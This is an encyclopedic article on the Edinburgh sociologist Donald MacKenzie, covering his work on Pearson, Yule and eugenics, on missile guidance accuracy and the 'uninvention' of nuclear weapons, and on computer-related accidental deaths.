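# Donald MacKenzie, Edinburgh sociologist of science, technology and markets

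## Training in Edinburgh and the study of British statistics

Donald MacKenzie, born in Inverness in 1950, is a British sociologist of science and technology who has taught at the University of Edinburgh since 1975. His field, science and technology studies (STS), examines how people make, accept and use scientific knowledge and technologies. MacKenzie studies how specialists come to trust technical knowledge and what happens when people act on it. He has done so in statistics, nuclear missile guidance, computer proof, financial markets and online advertising. His University of Edinburgh staff page, *Donald MacKenzie*, now also lists research on AI's foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which chatbots and AI agents run.

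MacKenzie sees mathematics as a link between these seemingly scattered topics. In the interview *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie 2018), he says that just about everything he has studied has a strong mathematical element. The bell-shaped Gaussian, or normal, distribution has kept turning up. Its two-dimensional form is on the cover of his first book, and the distribution also enters into missile guidance and was part of the models that mattered in the credit crisis.

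### From physics to the Science Studies Unit

MacKenzie came to Edinburgh in 1968 to study physics and moved over to applied mathematics partway through. British Petroleum paid him as a university apprentice but did not oblige him to work for the company afterwards. It was the time of the student movement, and he was a radical. He went to meetings of the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, where the key local figure was David Edge, founder of the university's Science Studies Unit. In his third year he took a course in the sociology of science from Barry Barnes, a member of the Unit, purely as an extra that earned no credit. He loved it. (He warns that he may have the order of events slightly wrong. Oral history is one of his own research tools, and being on the other end of it made him wonder how far to trust anyone's memory.)

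MacKenzie graduated in 1972 with first-class honours, turned away from BP and began a PhD in the Unit under Barnes. He remembers the doctorate as collective work. Barnes and his colleague David Bloor took an interest in what their students found because it might be useful to them. Gary Werskey, the Unit's historian, shared a large communal house with MacKenzie and taught him a good deal about doing history, which he knew nothing about as a mathematics student.

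MacKenzie planned to study how a new scientific speciality comes into being, and statistics suited him because it was young and close to his degree. In his early reading he found that Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and R.A. Fisher, who led British statistics one after another, had all been eugenicists, meaning that they wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Around the end of MacKenzie's first term, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan published an article on how eugenics had influenced Galton's statistics. MacKenzie now asked instead how the commitment to eugenics had affected the mathematics.

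MacKenzie needed a job before he finished his PhD, and it didn't have to be an academic one. The Gas Board, which wanted operations researchers to design its grid, turned him down. Edinburgh's sociology department hired him in 1975 to teach statistics to sociology undergraduates, and he completed the PhD in 1978. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he taught in the Science Studies Unit for a year in 1983–84, became a reader in 1988 and was made professor with a personal chair in 1992. He also spent periods at Deakin University in Australia, MIT, the École des Mines in Paris and Harvard.

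Honours for his work as a whole came later. The Royal Society of Edinburgh elected him a fellow in 2001, as did the British Academy in 2004, and the Academy of Social Sciences elected him in 2011. He received the John Desmond Bernal Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science in 2005, his university's Chancellor's Award for Research in 2006, and the Leonardo da Vinci Medal of the Society for the History of Technology in 2022.

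### The Strong Programme and interest explanations

When MacKenzie joined the Unit, its members were working out what Bloor called the Strong Programme. Sociologists had tended to look for social causes, such as ambition or ideology, only when scientists got things wrong, and to treat the evidence as enough to explain true beliefs. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor set four requirements for explaining a belief. An account should say what caused the belief and be impartial as to whether it is true or false. It should also be symmetrical, using the same types of cause either way, and reflexive, so that the sociologist's own beliefs are open to the same treatment. Bloor allowed for other kinds of cause working alongside social ones. The programme became well known far outside Edinburgh, though Schyfter and MacKenzie record MacKenzie's view that much of its influence rested on a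 misconception of what it was about.

One way to apply the programme is through an interest explanation, which explains a scientist's preference for a theory or method by the social or professional goals that the preference served. The natural place to try one is a dispute in which competent people had the same facts and still disagreed, since the facts alone will not explain the difference. Mathematics is an especially demanding test because if logic alone settles questions anywhere, it should do so there.

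MacKenzie's thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, examined two disputes involving Karl Pearson. In one, Pearson and his followers fought William Bateson and the early Mendelians over heredity. In the other, Pearson fought his former student George Udny Yule over how to measure association. MacKenzie suggested that divergent social interests had started both quarrels and kept them going. The thesis grew into *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981). Its central claim about Galton, Pearson and Fisher, as it appears in a review by A.W.F. Edwards, in *Hereditary Genius*, is that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". Claiming that eugenics shaped a formula is much bolder than claiming that a eugenicist might take up statistics to study heredity, and MacKenzie could make the case in most detail from Pearson's quarrel with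 Yule.

### Pearson, Yule and the two-by-two table

By the 1890s statisticians had a good measure of how closely two measured quantities go together, the correlation coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1 and is about a half for the heights of fathers and sons. But it requires measurements, and a lot of data consists only of categories, such as vaccinated or not, and recovered or dead. Sorting people by two such attributes gives a table of four counts.

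| | Second attribute present | Second attribute absent |
|---|---|---|
| **First attribute present** | a | b |
| **First attribute absent** | c | d |

Yule's answer, from 1900, was the coefficient

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc).

Q is calculated from only the four counts in the table. It is zero when the attributes are independent and reaches 1 or −1 at the extremes. In Personality Project's *Yule*, a manual page for statistical software, the product ad is the number of pairs of people who agree in their ordering on the two attributes, bc is the number who disagree, and Q is the difference as a share of the total. For a table with the counts 40, 10, 10 and 40, ad is 1,600 and bc is 100, so Q is 1,500/1,700, or about 0.88.

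Pearson, also in 1900, further assumed that each category was a coarse record of a quantity that varies continuously, as "tall" and "short" are coarse records of height, and that the two hidden quantities jointly follow a normal distribution. This distribution can be pictured as a bell-shaped hill, divided into four pieces by one straight cut for each attribute. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, defines Pearson's tetrachoric coefficient as the correlation at which the volumes of the four pieces match the shares in the four cells.

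When both cuts fall exactly in the middle, as in the example, the share in the first cell is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, where r is the correlation. That share is 0.40, so arcsin(r) = 0.3π and r = sin(0.3π), about 0.81. With cuts elsewhere there is generally no simple formula, and Pearson published tables throughout his career to make r easier to compute.

Real data could produce a much larger gap between the measures than the one between 0.88 and 0.81. Pearson's examples in 1900 included 2,081 smallpox patients from the records of London's Metropolitan Asylums Board. Of the vaccinated, 1,562 recovered and 42 died; of the unvaccinated, 383 recovered and 94 died. Another table recorded diphtheria patients treated with and without antitoxin serum. The comparison below adds the phi coefficient, which Yule also proposed in 1912. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated with each variable's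 two categories scored as 0 and 1.

| Counts (a, b, c, d) | Yule's Q | Tetrachoric | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 40, 10, 10, 40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Smallpox: 1,562, 42, 383, 94 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Diphtheria: 319, 143, 177, 289 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Yule's main complaint was about the hidden quantities. In Yule (1912), *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, he pointed out that the unvaccinated are all equally unvaccinated, and that those who have died of smallpox "are all equally dead". Pearson answered in 1913 with David Heron, in a reply of almost 200 pages. Death and recovery, they wrote, stand in for the severity of the attack, which is continuous, and so is the immunity that vaccination confers. Did Mr Yule, they asked, look upon death "as the addition of one unit to recovery"? They feared irreparable damage to statistics if Yule's views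 won out, and complained that Yule's textbook had brought Q back into use. (The book, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, set an exercise on Pearson's own data about the inheritance of mental and moral characters.)

Both men had a point. Many categories do divide up an underlying continuum, but nobody can check from four counts whether the underlying quantities are normally distributed. It was odd for Pearson to assume they were, since he had spent the 1890s attacking the assumption that the normal curve fits everything, as *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* recounts.

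Ekström thinks the fight was unnecessary. He proves that, for tables with fixed row and column proportions, phi and the tetrachoric coefficient rise and fall together, and both are zero exactly when the attributes are independent. The choice between them should therefore hardly change a researcher's conclusions. That seems right for a single table, but it fails when someone compares tables whose proportions differ, as Pearson wanted to do. In the smallpox and diphtheria figures, for example, the diphtheria association is slightly stronger than the smallpox one when measured by phi, but weaker when measured by the tetrachoric coefficient.

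### How eugenics came into the formula

MacKenzie's explanation, set out in "Statistical Theory and Social Interests" (1978) and again in the book, starts with what Pearson needed from a measure of association. Pearson wanted to know how strongly people inherit their characteristics, especially mental ones, and to compare that with the influence of upbringing. He could use the ordinary correlation coefficient for height, but his data on eye colour, temperament and ability were in categories. To say that children inherit ability as strongly as height, he needed a coefficient for categories that was comparable with the one for measurements. The tetrachoric coefficient was meant to meet this need, since it estimates the correlation he would have found had he been able to measure these characteristics. Yule's Q does not estimate that correlation, but Yule had no strong commitment to eugenics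 and no similar need. He could accept a measure that summarised the table without assuming anything about variables underlying the categories.

Pearson's 1910 lecture on nature and nurture shows how he used a common scale, the correlation coefficient, to compare heredity with environment. According to Magnello's *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics* (1999), he reported correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings for physical characteristics, and of 0.00 to 0.11 between children's traits and such conditions as the father's wages or the mother's employment. He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. Magnello thinks he relied too heavily on his numbers, and lists several ways in which the low correlations could have been artefacts. Pearson's inference also depends on coefficients from quite different kinds of data being comparable.

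MacKenzie's argument ends by linking eugenics to social class. Eugenics ranked people by inherited ability, which flattered the professional middle class, whose members owed their position to their education and intellect rather than to land or capital. He concludes that class interests influenced the mathematics indirectly, through eugenics.

In this chain, the link between Pearson's research goals and his coefficient is fairly strong, because we can see what the coefficient did for him that Q could not. The link between his class and his eugenics is weaker. Pearson was an exceptional man, and MacKenzie concedes in the book that in his case there is only a "match" between beliefs and social interests.

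### The objections

Sociologists attacked MacKenzie's use of interests to explain scientists' choices. In "Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science" (1981), Steve Woolgar objected that analysts infer interests rather than observe them, sometimes from the same choices the interests are supposed to explain. Scientists also regularly accuse one another of having interests, and Woolgar wanted sociologists to study how people construct these accusations instead of making their own. MacKenzie replied within the year in "Interests, Positivism and History", defending interest explanation as a form of historical reasoning. Steven Yearley then argued that a "cognitive interest" could be either a goal of inquiry in general, such as prediction, or the goal of a particular social group, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the other. MacKenzie answered Yearley in 1984.

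Woolgar's worry about circularity does little to weaken the eugenic part of the Pearson case, because Pearson's commitment to eugenics is documented independently of his choice of coefficient. In a 1912 lecture on eugenics, quoted in the teaching slides *Week 04 Statistics and eugenics*, he said that the task of showing that Darwinism applies to human beings had been "for many years the raison d'etre of my statistical work". Heron, his co-author against Yule, held a fellowship in Pearson's Eugenics Laboratory. The class part is more vulnerable to Woolgar's worry, and Yearley's distinction also applies to it, since wanting a common scale is a technical goal that a researcher from any class might have had.

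Another complaint was that the dispute needed no social explanation. The engineer Philip Sullivan argued in *A House Built on Sand* (1998), a collection from the "science wars", the 1990s quarrel over whether sociologists were undermining science, that technical considerations could account for it. MacKenzie replied twice in 1999, in "The Science Wars and the Past's Quiet Voices" and "The Zero-Sum Assumption". The second title refers to the idea he was rejecting, that giving more credit to social causes means giving less to evidence and logic. On the Strong Programme's terms, Pearson can have had perfectly good mathematical reasons, but sociologists must still explain why those reasons persuaded him more than they did Yule, who understood them just as well.

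Edwards, a Cambridge geneticist, had raised a version of Sullivan's complaint when the book came out. He called the book thorough and well written but thought its social theory unnecessary, "for where it is successful it is obvious". He accepted that Galton's background had shaped him, as everyone's does, but saw no theory in that. He added that if sociologists can ask what drives scientists, scientists can ask the same of sociologists. Bloor had already conceded this in his fourth requirement, which weakens that last objection.

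Edwards's factual objections are more damaging. MacKenzie had written that Bateson defended traditional Cambridge even though his career there was largely unsuccessful. Edwards showed that the university had gone out of its way to keep Bateson and had elected him to a chair. Edwards also thought the theory failed for Fisher. Fisher spent his school mathematics prizes on natural history books and gave his first important paper on heredity as an undergraduate, so his eugenics more likely grew out of his science than the reverse. MacKenzie half admits this in the book, where he writes that the explanation of what was new in Fisher's statistics must, in general, "be sought elsewhere". Edwards was much kinder to the chapter on the two-by-two table, which he said broke new ground. But he offered no rival account of that dispute, and it is hard to see how MacKenzie's explanation of it could count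 as obvious.

The most direct historical challenge came from Magnello, who examined Pearson's working life at University College London. Pearson ran a Biometric Laboratory and, from 1907, a separate Eugenics Laboratory, which he took on reluctantly as a favour to the ageing Galton. Pearson told Galton that his own biometric methods were not what eugenics needed. The Eugenics Laboratory worked mainly with family pedigrees and actuarial death rates. Its staff did use the tetrachoric coefficient, but as one of four correlation methods, each suited to a different kind of data. Pearson thought it inappropriate for Mendelian categories, which have no underlying continuum. By Magnello's count, Pearson published 49 papers on eugenics, a small fraction of his output.

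This makes it difficult to treat Pearson's statistics as a form of eugenics. The narrower claim about the coefficient is easier to defend. Pearson devised the coefficient seven years before he took over the Eugenics Laboratory, so we cannot tell from the methods used there why he wanted it. But the early date also counts against the claim, because he published the coefficient in a series on the theory of evolution, and Ekström thinks evolution and natural selection were his main concern at the time. Even his 1912 remark needs some care, since he made it to an audience for eugenics and, as Magnello observes, he was a master at suiting his words to his listeners. On balance, there seems to be better evidence that eugenics helps to explain why Pearson valued the coefficient, and fought for it so fiercely, than that it explains why he invented it.

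Later writers have taken the connection between statistics and eugenics further than MacKenzie did. *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, finds remnants of eugenic influence in correlation itself and in the sciences that now depend on it. It appeared after University College London had removed Galton's and Pearson's names from its lecture theatres. MacKenzie's argument does not commit him to any of this, because under the Strong Programme's principle of impartiality, a method's origins do not decide whether it is sound. In the interview by Schyfter and MacKenzie, he complains that newcomers to STS treat the social formation of scientific knowledge as a solved problem, when the field has only snippets of insight into it, and he names mathematics as the most obvious gap.

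## Missile guidance and the social shaping of technology

MacKenzie moved from studying science to studying technology in the early 1980s. As Schyfter and MacKenzie record, he thinks science studies only really became science *and technology* studies in that decade, when he, Trevor Pinch and other sociologists began studying technology and met historians of technology. He probably turned to weapons because of his politics. He belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which wants Britain to give up its nuclear arms, and in 1983 and 1984 he wrote on militarism and nuclear war planning for left-wing journals. A 1984 article on Marx's view of machinery won him the Usher Prize of the Society for the History of Technology. That September he started work on missile guidance, with a Nuffield Foundation grant of £2,972.

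### "Best for whom?"

In 1985 MacKenzie and the sociologist Judy Wajcman published *The Social Shaping of Technology*, a collection of readings, with a second edition in 1999. They argued against technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society then has to adapt. Determinists usually say that a design won because it was the best. In *Knowing Machines*, a book of his essays, MacKenzie (1996) replies that we must always ask "Best for whom?" Workers and employers, or women and men, may want different things from the same machine.

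Feminist research supplied some of the best cases. Cynthia Cockburn, with whom MacKenzie had co-written a socialist book about the state in 1980, studied typesetting. Newspaper compositors in Britain were nearly all men, and their craft depended on the Linotype machine's unusual keyboard. The electronics of computerised typesetting would have worked with that keyboard, but the new machines came with an ordinary typewriter layout, which women office workers already knew and which made much of the men's skill worthless. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, whose article on Galton had redirected MacKenzie's PhD, studied why American kitchens have electric refrigerators, which hum, rather than silent gas ones. Gas refrigerators had few parts that could break, but the makers of electric ones had far more money for development and marketing.

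Money spent early can also make a technology better. The more people adopt a design, the more engineers learn about it and the more firms invest in it, so it improves while its rivals stagnate. The winning design may end up superior partly because more people adopted it. Expectations can also help to fulfill themselves. When chip makers believe that the number of components on a chip will keep doubling, they plan and invest accordingly, which helps to make it happen. MacKenzie doesn't think belief is enough, though. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, but that didn't happen. He also admits that sociologists of technology, himself included, had said far too little about economics.

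A 1984 workshop at Twente in the Netherlands helped to establish this kind of research and led to *The Social Construction of Technological Systems* (1987), which includes a chapter by MacKenzie on missile accuracy. He remembers the workshop as taking place in 1987, an easy mistake because the book came out that year and his CV lists talks at Twente in both 1984 and 1987.

### How a missile finds its way

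In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) MacKenzie follows missile guidance from its origins to the weapons of the 1980s. His interviewees ranged from engineers to two former defence secretaries, Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. In 1993 the book shared the American Sociological Association's Merton Award and won the Fleck Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science.

A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight. After that the warhead coasts, so where it lands depends almost entirely on its position, speed and direction when the thrust stops. Inertial guidance works these out from inside the missile, with no radio signal for an enemy to jam. Gyroscopes hold a small platform at a fixed angle while the missile turns around it, and accelerometers on the platform measure acceleration in three directions. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get velocity,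 then adds up the velocity to get position. It compares the missile's velocity with the velocity that would carry the warhead to its target from that position, steers to reduce the difference, and shuts off the thrust when the difference reaches zero.

Accelerometers can't measure gravity, so the missile's computer has to calculate gravity's pull from a stored model of the Earth. At intercontinental range, a velocity error of one foot per second when the thrust stops makes the missile miss by roughly a nautical mile.

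Some physicists had doubted that inertial navigation could work at all, because an instrument sealed inside a moving aircraft cannot distinguish tilting from accelerating and so seemed to have no way of detecting which way is down. Charles Stark Draper of MIT built systems that behaved like a pendulum as long as the Earth's radius. Such a pendulum would take 84 minutes to swing and keep pointing at the centre of the Earth however the aircraft moved. In 1953 one of his systems navigated a flight from Massachusetts to Los Angeles. Study questions on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this "problem of the vertical" as going from a physical impossibility to a "technical difficulty". They also present Draper as a "heterogeneous engineer", someone who has to build support for a device as well as the device itself. Draper had to win over the armed services.

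The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of a missile's warheads should land. MacKenzie's estimates range from about two nautical miles for the first Polaris submarine missile (1960) to about 0.06 nautical miles (110 metres) for the land-based MX of the 1980s.

What such an improvement is worth depends on the target. If the errors follow the two-dimensional normal distribution, and centre on the target, the chance of landing within a distance R of it is

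P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²).

Suppose a warhead must land within 300 metres to destroy a buried missile silo. Its chance of doing so is 6 per cent with a CEP of 1,000 metres, 50 per cent with a CEP of 300 metres, and 99 per cent with a CEP of 110 metres. Against a large city, the difference between 1,000 metres and 110 hardly matters.

### Why accuracy was not a natural path

MacKenzie denied that missiles were bound to become more accurate, because someone had to want the accuracy needed to hit missile silos. Many in the US Air Force did, because they wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war by destroying the other side's weapons. The Navy at first wanted Polaris for retaliation against cities, and cared more about getting it to sea quickly than about accuracy.

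MacKenzie studied the Navy's case with Graham Spinardi, who completed a PhD under him in 1988 on the submarine missiles from Polaris to Trident. Their two-part article of the same year follows the guidance systems to Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to threaten silos. It won the US Navy Prize in Naval History in 1989. The Navy achieved this accuracy through years of argument among its own offices, its contractors and the Pentagon. In a passage that Beauman (2020) reproduces, MacKenzie compares nuclear politics to office politics, which strikes an outsider as "intricate, devious, and boring". He thinks people overlook it because they expect grander forces to be at work.

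Inertial navigation developed differently in civil aviation than in missiles because it had different customers. Once it was accurate enough to get airlines across an ocean, they wanted it to be cheaper and more reliable. They helped the laser gyroscope succeed, though it was no more accurate than the best mechanical ones.

MacKenzie argues that American and Soviet missiles became more accurate over several generations because institutions kept pursuing accuracy, although the trend looks very much like a natural path. Laboratories proposed the next improvement, the services expected it, and each side feared that the other would improve accuracy first, so the funding continued. He makes a good case that organisations decided when and where accuracy improved. It is harder to show that missiles might have stayed inaccurate, because each of the two rival states had reasons to threaten the other's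 silos.

### What a missile test proves

These missiles have never been used in war, so their CEP figures rest on tests. In those tests, American land-based missiles flew from California to Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll. In a war they would fly from silos further inland and over the Arctic, where gravity differs slightly, and come down through different weather. Their crews would also lack the weeks of preparation that test crews had.

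Critics emphasised this. An article in The New York Review of Books, based on interviews with scientists and former officials, concentrated on "bias", the distance between the centre of a scatter of warheads and the target. Shots with a small CEP fall close together, but they may all land in the wrong place. In the example above, a bias of 300 metres would cut the 99 per cent chance of destroying the silo to less than half. Defenders of the missiles replied that they understood the Earth's gravity well enough to correct for the different route.

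MacKenzie asked why the tests could not settle the dispute, rather than who was right. Anyone who uses test results to predict how a missile would perform in a war has to judge that test and wartime conditions are alike in every way that matters, and another hundred flights to Kwajalein would not prove that they are. In a passage that Loukissas (2006) highlights in *Reading Response*, MacKenzie asks whether some part of the technical is, in the end, "genuinely insulated from politics". His study of testing suggests that no part is. Some CEP estimates can still be better than others. Better gravity measurements, for example, remove one source of doubt, though they can't show that nobody has overlooked another.

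### The certainty trough

People's doubts about missile accuracy seemed to follow a pattern, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough. He drew it as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the people who produce the knowledge. Guidance engineers and test analysts are closest, and have real doubts because they know about the approximations and awkward results behind the published figure. Uncertainty is lowest a little further out, among people who are committed to the missile but did not produce the knowledge about it, such as programme managers and the officers who will use it. They see the published figure but not these problems. Uncertainty is highest among people who distrust the whole institution, such as opponents of nuclear weapons, or who back a rival technology, such as Air Force supporters of the manned bomber.

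MacKenzie (1998) says in *The Certainty Trough* that several pieces of research suggest the trough pattern, and he calls the idea that confidence simply rises with familiarity an oversimplification. His evidence in the missile case comes from interviews, not a survey, and the curve is a sketch with no units. Nuclear weapons designers whom he and Spinardi interviewed later fit the near end of the curve. One said that the computer programs they relied on explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50.

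The curve conflates how much people know about a technology with how loyal they are to it. It works best when makers and users are different people. Climate scientists often both build and use models, and they may have reasons to play down a model's faults, so the makers will not always be the best judges of how far to trust it.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the bomb can in part be uninvented, though people on all sides of the nuclear debate tend to agree that it cannot. Their case depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, the skill that they learn by practice and from skilled people. Tacit knowledge dies out if nobody passes it on. If building a bomb requires it, then after a long enough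 gap, perhaps two generations, a state with all the old paperwork would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the idea to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, five days before the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

The paper, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, presents three kinds of evidence. The first comes from the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, guessed that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had turned out to be practical.

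The second kind comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, limited to unclassified matters. Designers repeatedly mentioned "judgment", a feel for what would work that they could not get from theory or a computer. They estimated that a new designer, even one with the right physics background, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One thought the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

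The third is the record of how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Both set out to copy the American design, but the Soviet Union took about four years and Britain about five, longer than the original project. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment abroad but still had no bomb by 1991, and a shortage of skilled people was one of its main weaknesses.

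MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge gaps in this argument. The designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so it suited them to say that nothing could replace experience, though the few who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Most of the designers had worked only on sophisticated weapons. The early programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, so the years they took don't show how hard the design was. Anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out an easier way to make a crude weapon.

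The standard counter-example, the Nth Country Experiment, is older than their paper. The Livermore weapons laboratory ran it in the 1960s, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes it. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified information, and they produced a credible design. This counts against the strongest reading of the designers' testimony, at least for simple weapons. But the three never had to build anything, and much of the historical evidence is about the trouble people had turning a design into a working device.

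Later writers have disagreed more about what follows from the argument. Some people hope that disarmed states could still deter one another, because each could quickly rebuild its weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the analyst Christopher Ford's warning that re-learning weapons design after a long absence could be "terribly hard", even if nobody can erase the basic knowledge. If Ford is right, those states could not count on rebuilding quickly. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck with Nuclear Weapons* makes a different objection, that people drop useless technologies all the time without forgetting how they work. On that view, uninvention is irrelevant. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, its institutions and what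 the weapons mean to people.

This more modest role seems about right, and MacKenzie and Spinardi come close to this view. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. A slower return to nuclear weapons would give other states more time to notice it.

They also thought that the nuclear powers might lose some of this knowledge by accident. The United States stopped testing between 1958 and 1961, and its designers came to trust their computer programs more. When tests resumed, one showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many of their weapons. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff, one of whom predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". That sounds like the certainty trough, with confidence growing as people lose touch with the tests. The American laboratories have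 since spent heavily on simulation and non-nuclear experiments, partly to preserve such skills, so governments can evidently resist this loss if they want to. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected Britain to develop no new warhead for at least a generation after Trident's, but it announced one in 2020.

### Hospitality and condemnation

The political theorist Langdon Winner disliked the tone of *Inventing Accuracy*. At a conference session on the book in Gothenburg, which MacKenzie's CV dates to 1992, Winner said that MacKenzie should have condemned the whole enterprise. MacKenzie and Wajcman had included Winner's best-known essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", in their reader.

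MacKenzie told Schyfter that he had found this "morally impossible". The weapons specialists had risked prison by talking to him, since they might have let slip something secret. He said that "you can't accept someone's hospitality and then denounce them". Interviewing also changes the interviewer, who has to learn to see the world as the other person does. He once supervised a feminist scholar who was deeply suspicious of test-tube babies and refused to interview the doctors who had pioneered them. He thought her wrong-headed at the time, but later decided that she had been right.

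His rule is consistent, but if people who intend to condemn a weapons laboratory should stay away, and people who go in should not condemn it, then those who know most about the laboratory will be the least free to say that it shouldn't exist. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, makes a complaint much like Winner's, citing MacKenzie's later work on finance as an example of scholars getting absorbed in intellectual puzzles and neglecting their subject's effects on society.

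MacKenzie did speak publicly about nuclear weapons, however. He campaigned with CND and was still a member in 2018. In 1986 he argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that missile accuracy offered an opportunity for arms control, and in 1989 he and Spinardi wrote a *Guardian* article called "True terror of Trident II". He could evidently oppose the weapons in public without denouncing the people who had talked to him. Winner might fairly have asked why he could not do the same in the book.

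## Computer accidents, mathematical proof and the scale of AI

By the early 1990s MacKenzie was asking how anyone can know that computers will work when it matters, a question he had already asked about missiles. Software was starting to control aircraft, radiotherapy machines and nuclear power stations. A complex system has far too many combinations of inputs and internal states for engineers to test them all. Installing three copies protects against a worn-out part, but not against a mistake in the design, which all three copies share.

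### Counting the dead

Writers on computer safety tended to discuss the same handful of disasters, and there was no overall record of deaths. For "Computer-Related Accidental Death" (1994), reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie searched every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann published reports of computer failures. He picked out apparent computer-related deaths up to the end of 1992 and looked for an official inquiry or independent report on each. He also asked robot makers and Britain's Health and Safety Executive about factory accidents, which newspapers often ignore.

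He counted a death if a programmable device had been an important cause of it, even if the device had worked as designed. He included, for example, the 290 people killed in 1988 when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system correctly tracked it as climbing. MacKenzie left out people killed by weapons that worked as intended. He also left out patients who died when London's new ambulance dispatch system failed in 1992, because the coroners seem to have thought that faster ambulances would not have saved them.

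MacKenzie counted 1,075 deaths, plus those of some cancer patients at a hospital in Staffordshire. Staff there had corrected radiation doses by hand for nine years without realising that the software already did so, and about 1,000 patients got too little radiation. The best estimate of the resulting deaths was "in the tens". MacKenzie gave his total as 1,100 ± 1,000, because a stricter definition would exclude most of the cases and the ones he had missed might double the number.

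Three air disasters, including the Iranian one, account for 816 of the 1,075 deaths. The last column below shows how the shares change without them.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share of all deaths | Share without the three largest disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 988 | 92% | 66% |
| Physical faults, mostly radio interference | 48 | 4% | 19% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% | 12% |
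| Too little information | 9 | 1% | 3% |

Nearly all the software deaths came from one rounding error in the Patriot, an American anti-missile system. Its clock counted in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so the computer stored a slightly smaller value, which made its times 0.0001 per cent short. An upgrade introduced a more accurate conversion, but the programmers missed one of the places that needed it, so different parts of the program used slightly different times. The gap grew while the system stayed on. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, enough for the radar to lose track of a fast missile. An Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in February 1991. The Army had already sent out a corrected program, which arrived the next day. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would also have cleared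 the error, but officials had presumed that nobody would run a Patriot for so long.

The 1992 crash of an Airbus near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people, is more typical of the list. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had set the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. The controls showed both settings as two-digit numbers. MacKenzie didn't like calling such cases just "human error". Designers know that people make mistakes and can allow for them, as they do for broken parts.

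He admitted that the data are poor. Most of the reports came from English-language newspapers, and he was sure that many deaths in automated factories were missing. Software errors leave no trace in the wreckage, so his figure of 3 per cent is probably too low. He also had no figures for how much people used these machines, so the study can't show whether they were safer than what they replaced. His main finding, that technical failure alone seldom killed anyone, is more reliable. Human-computer interaction still accounts for two-thirds of the deaths when the three big disasters are excluded.

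Reviewers of *Knowing Machines* had other complaints. Martin, an STS scholar in Australia, thought the study too narrow because it left out deaths from computerised weapons and from the manufacture of computers. Laithwaite, in *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*, objected that it was too obvious to mention that computers had killed fewer people than cars. MacKenzie did make that comparison, but he went on to ask the better question of why software so full of mistakes had killed so few people. He answered that engineers distrusted it, so they kept it away from the most dangerous jobs or backed it up with mechanical safeguards. He called this a self-negating prophecy, since the belief that computers were dangerous had helped to make them safe. The effect also works in reverse, because people who trust a computer completely stop checking it.

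### Arithmetic by committee

The Patriot's rounding error came from a decision about how to store numbers, one of many such decisions that engineers have to make. MacKenzie mentions a compound-interest problem to which four types of calculator gave four different answers, from about $293,500 to $334,900. Between 1977 and 1985, a committee of American engineers wrote a common standard for floating-point arithmetic, the form of calculation that computers use for most scientific work.

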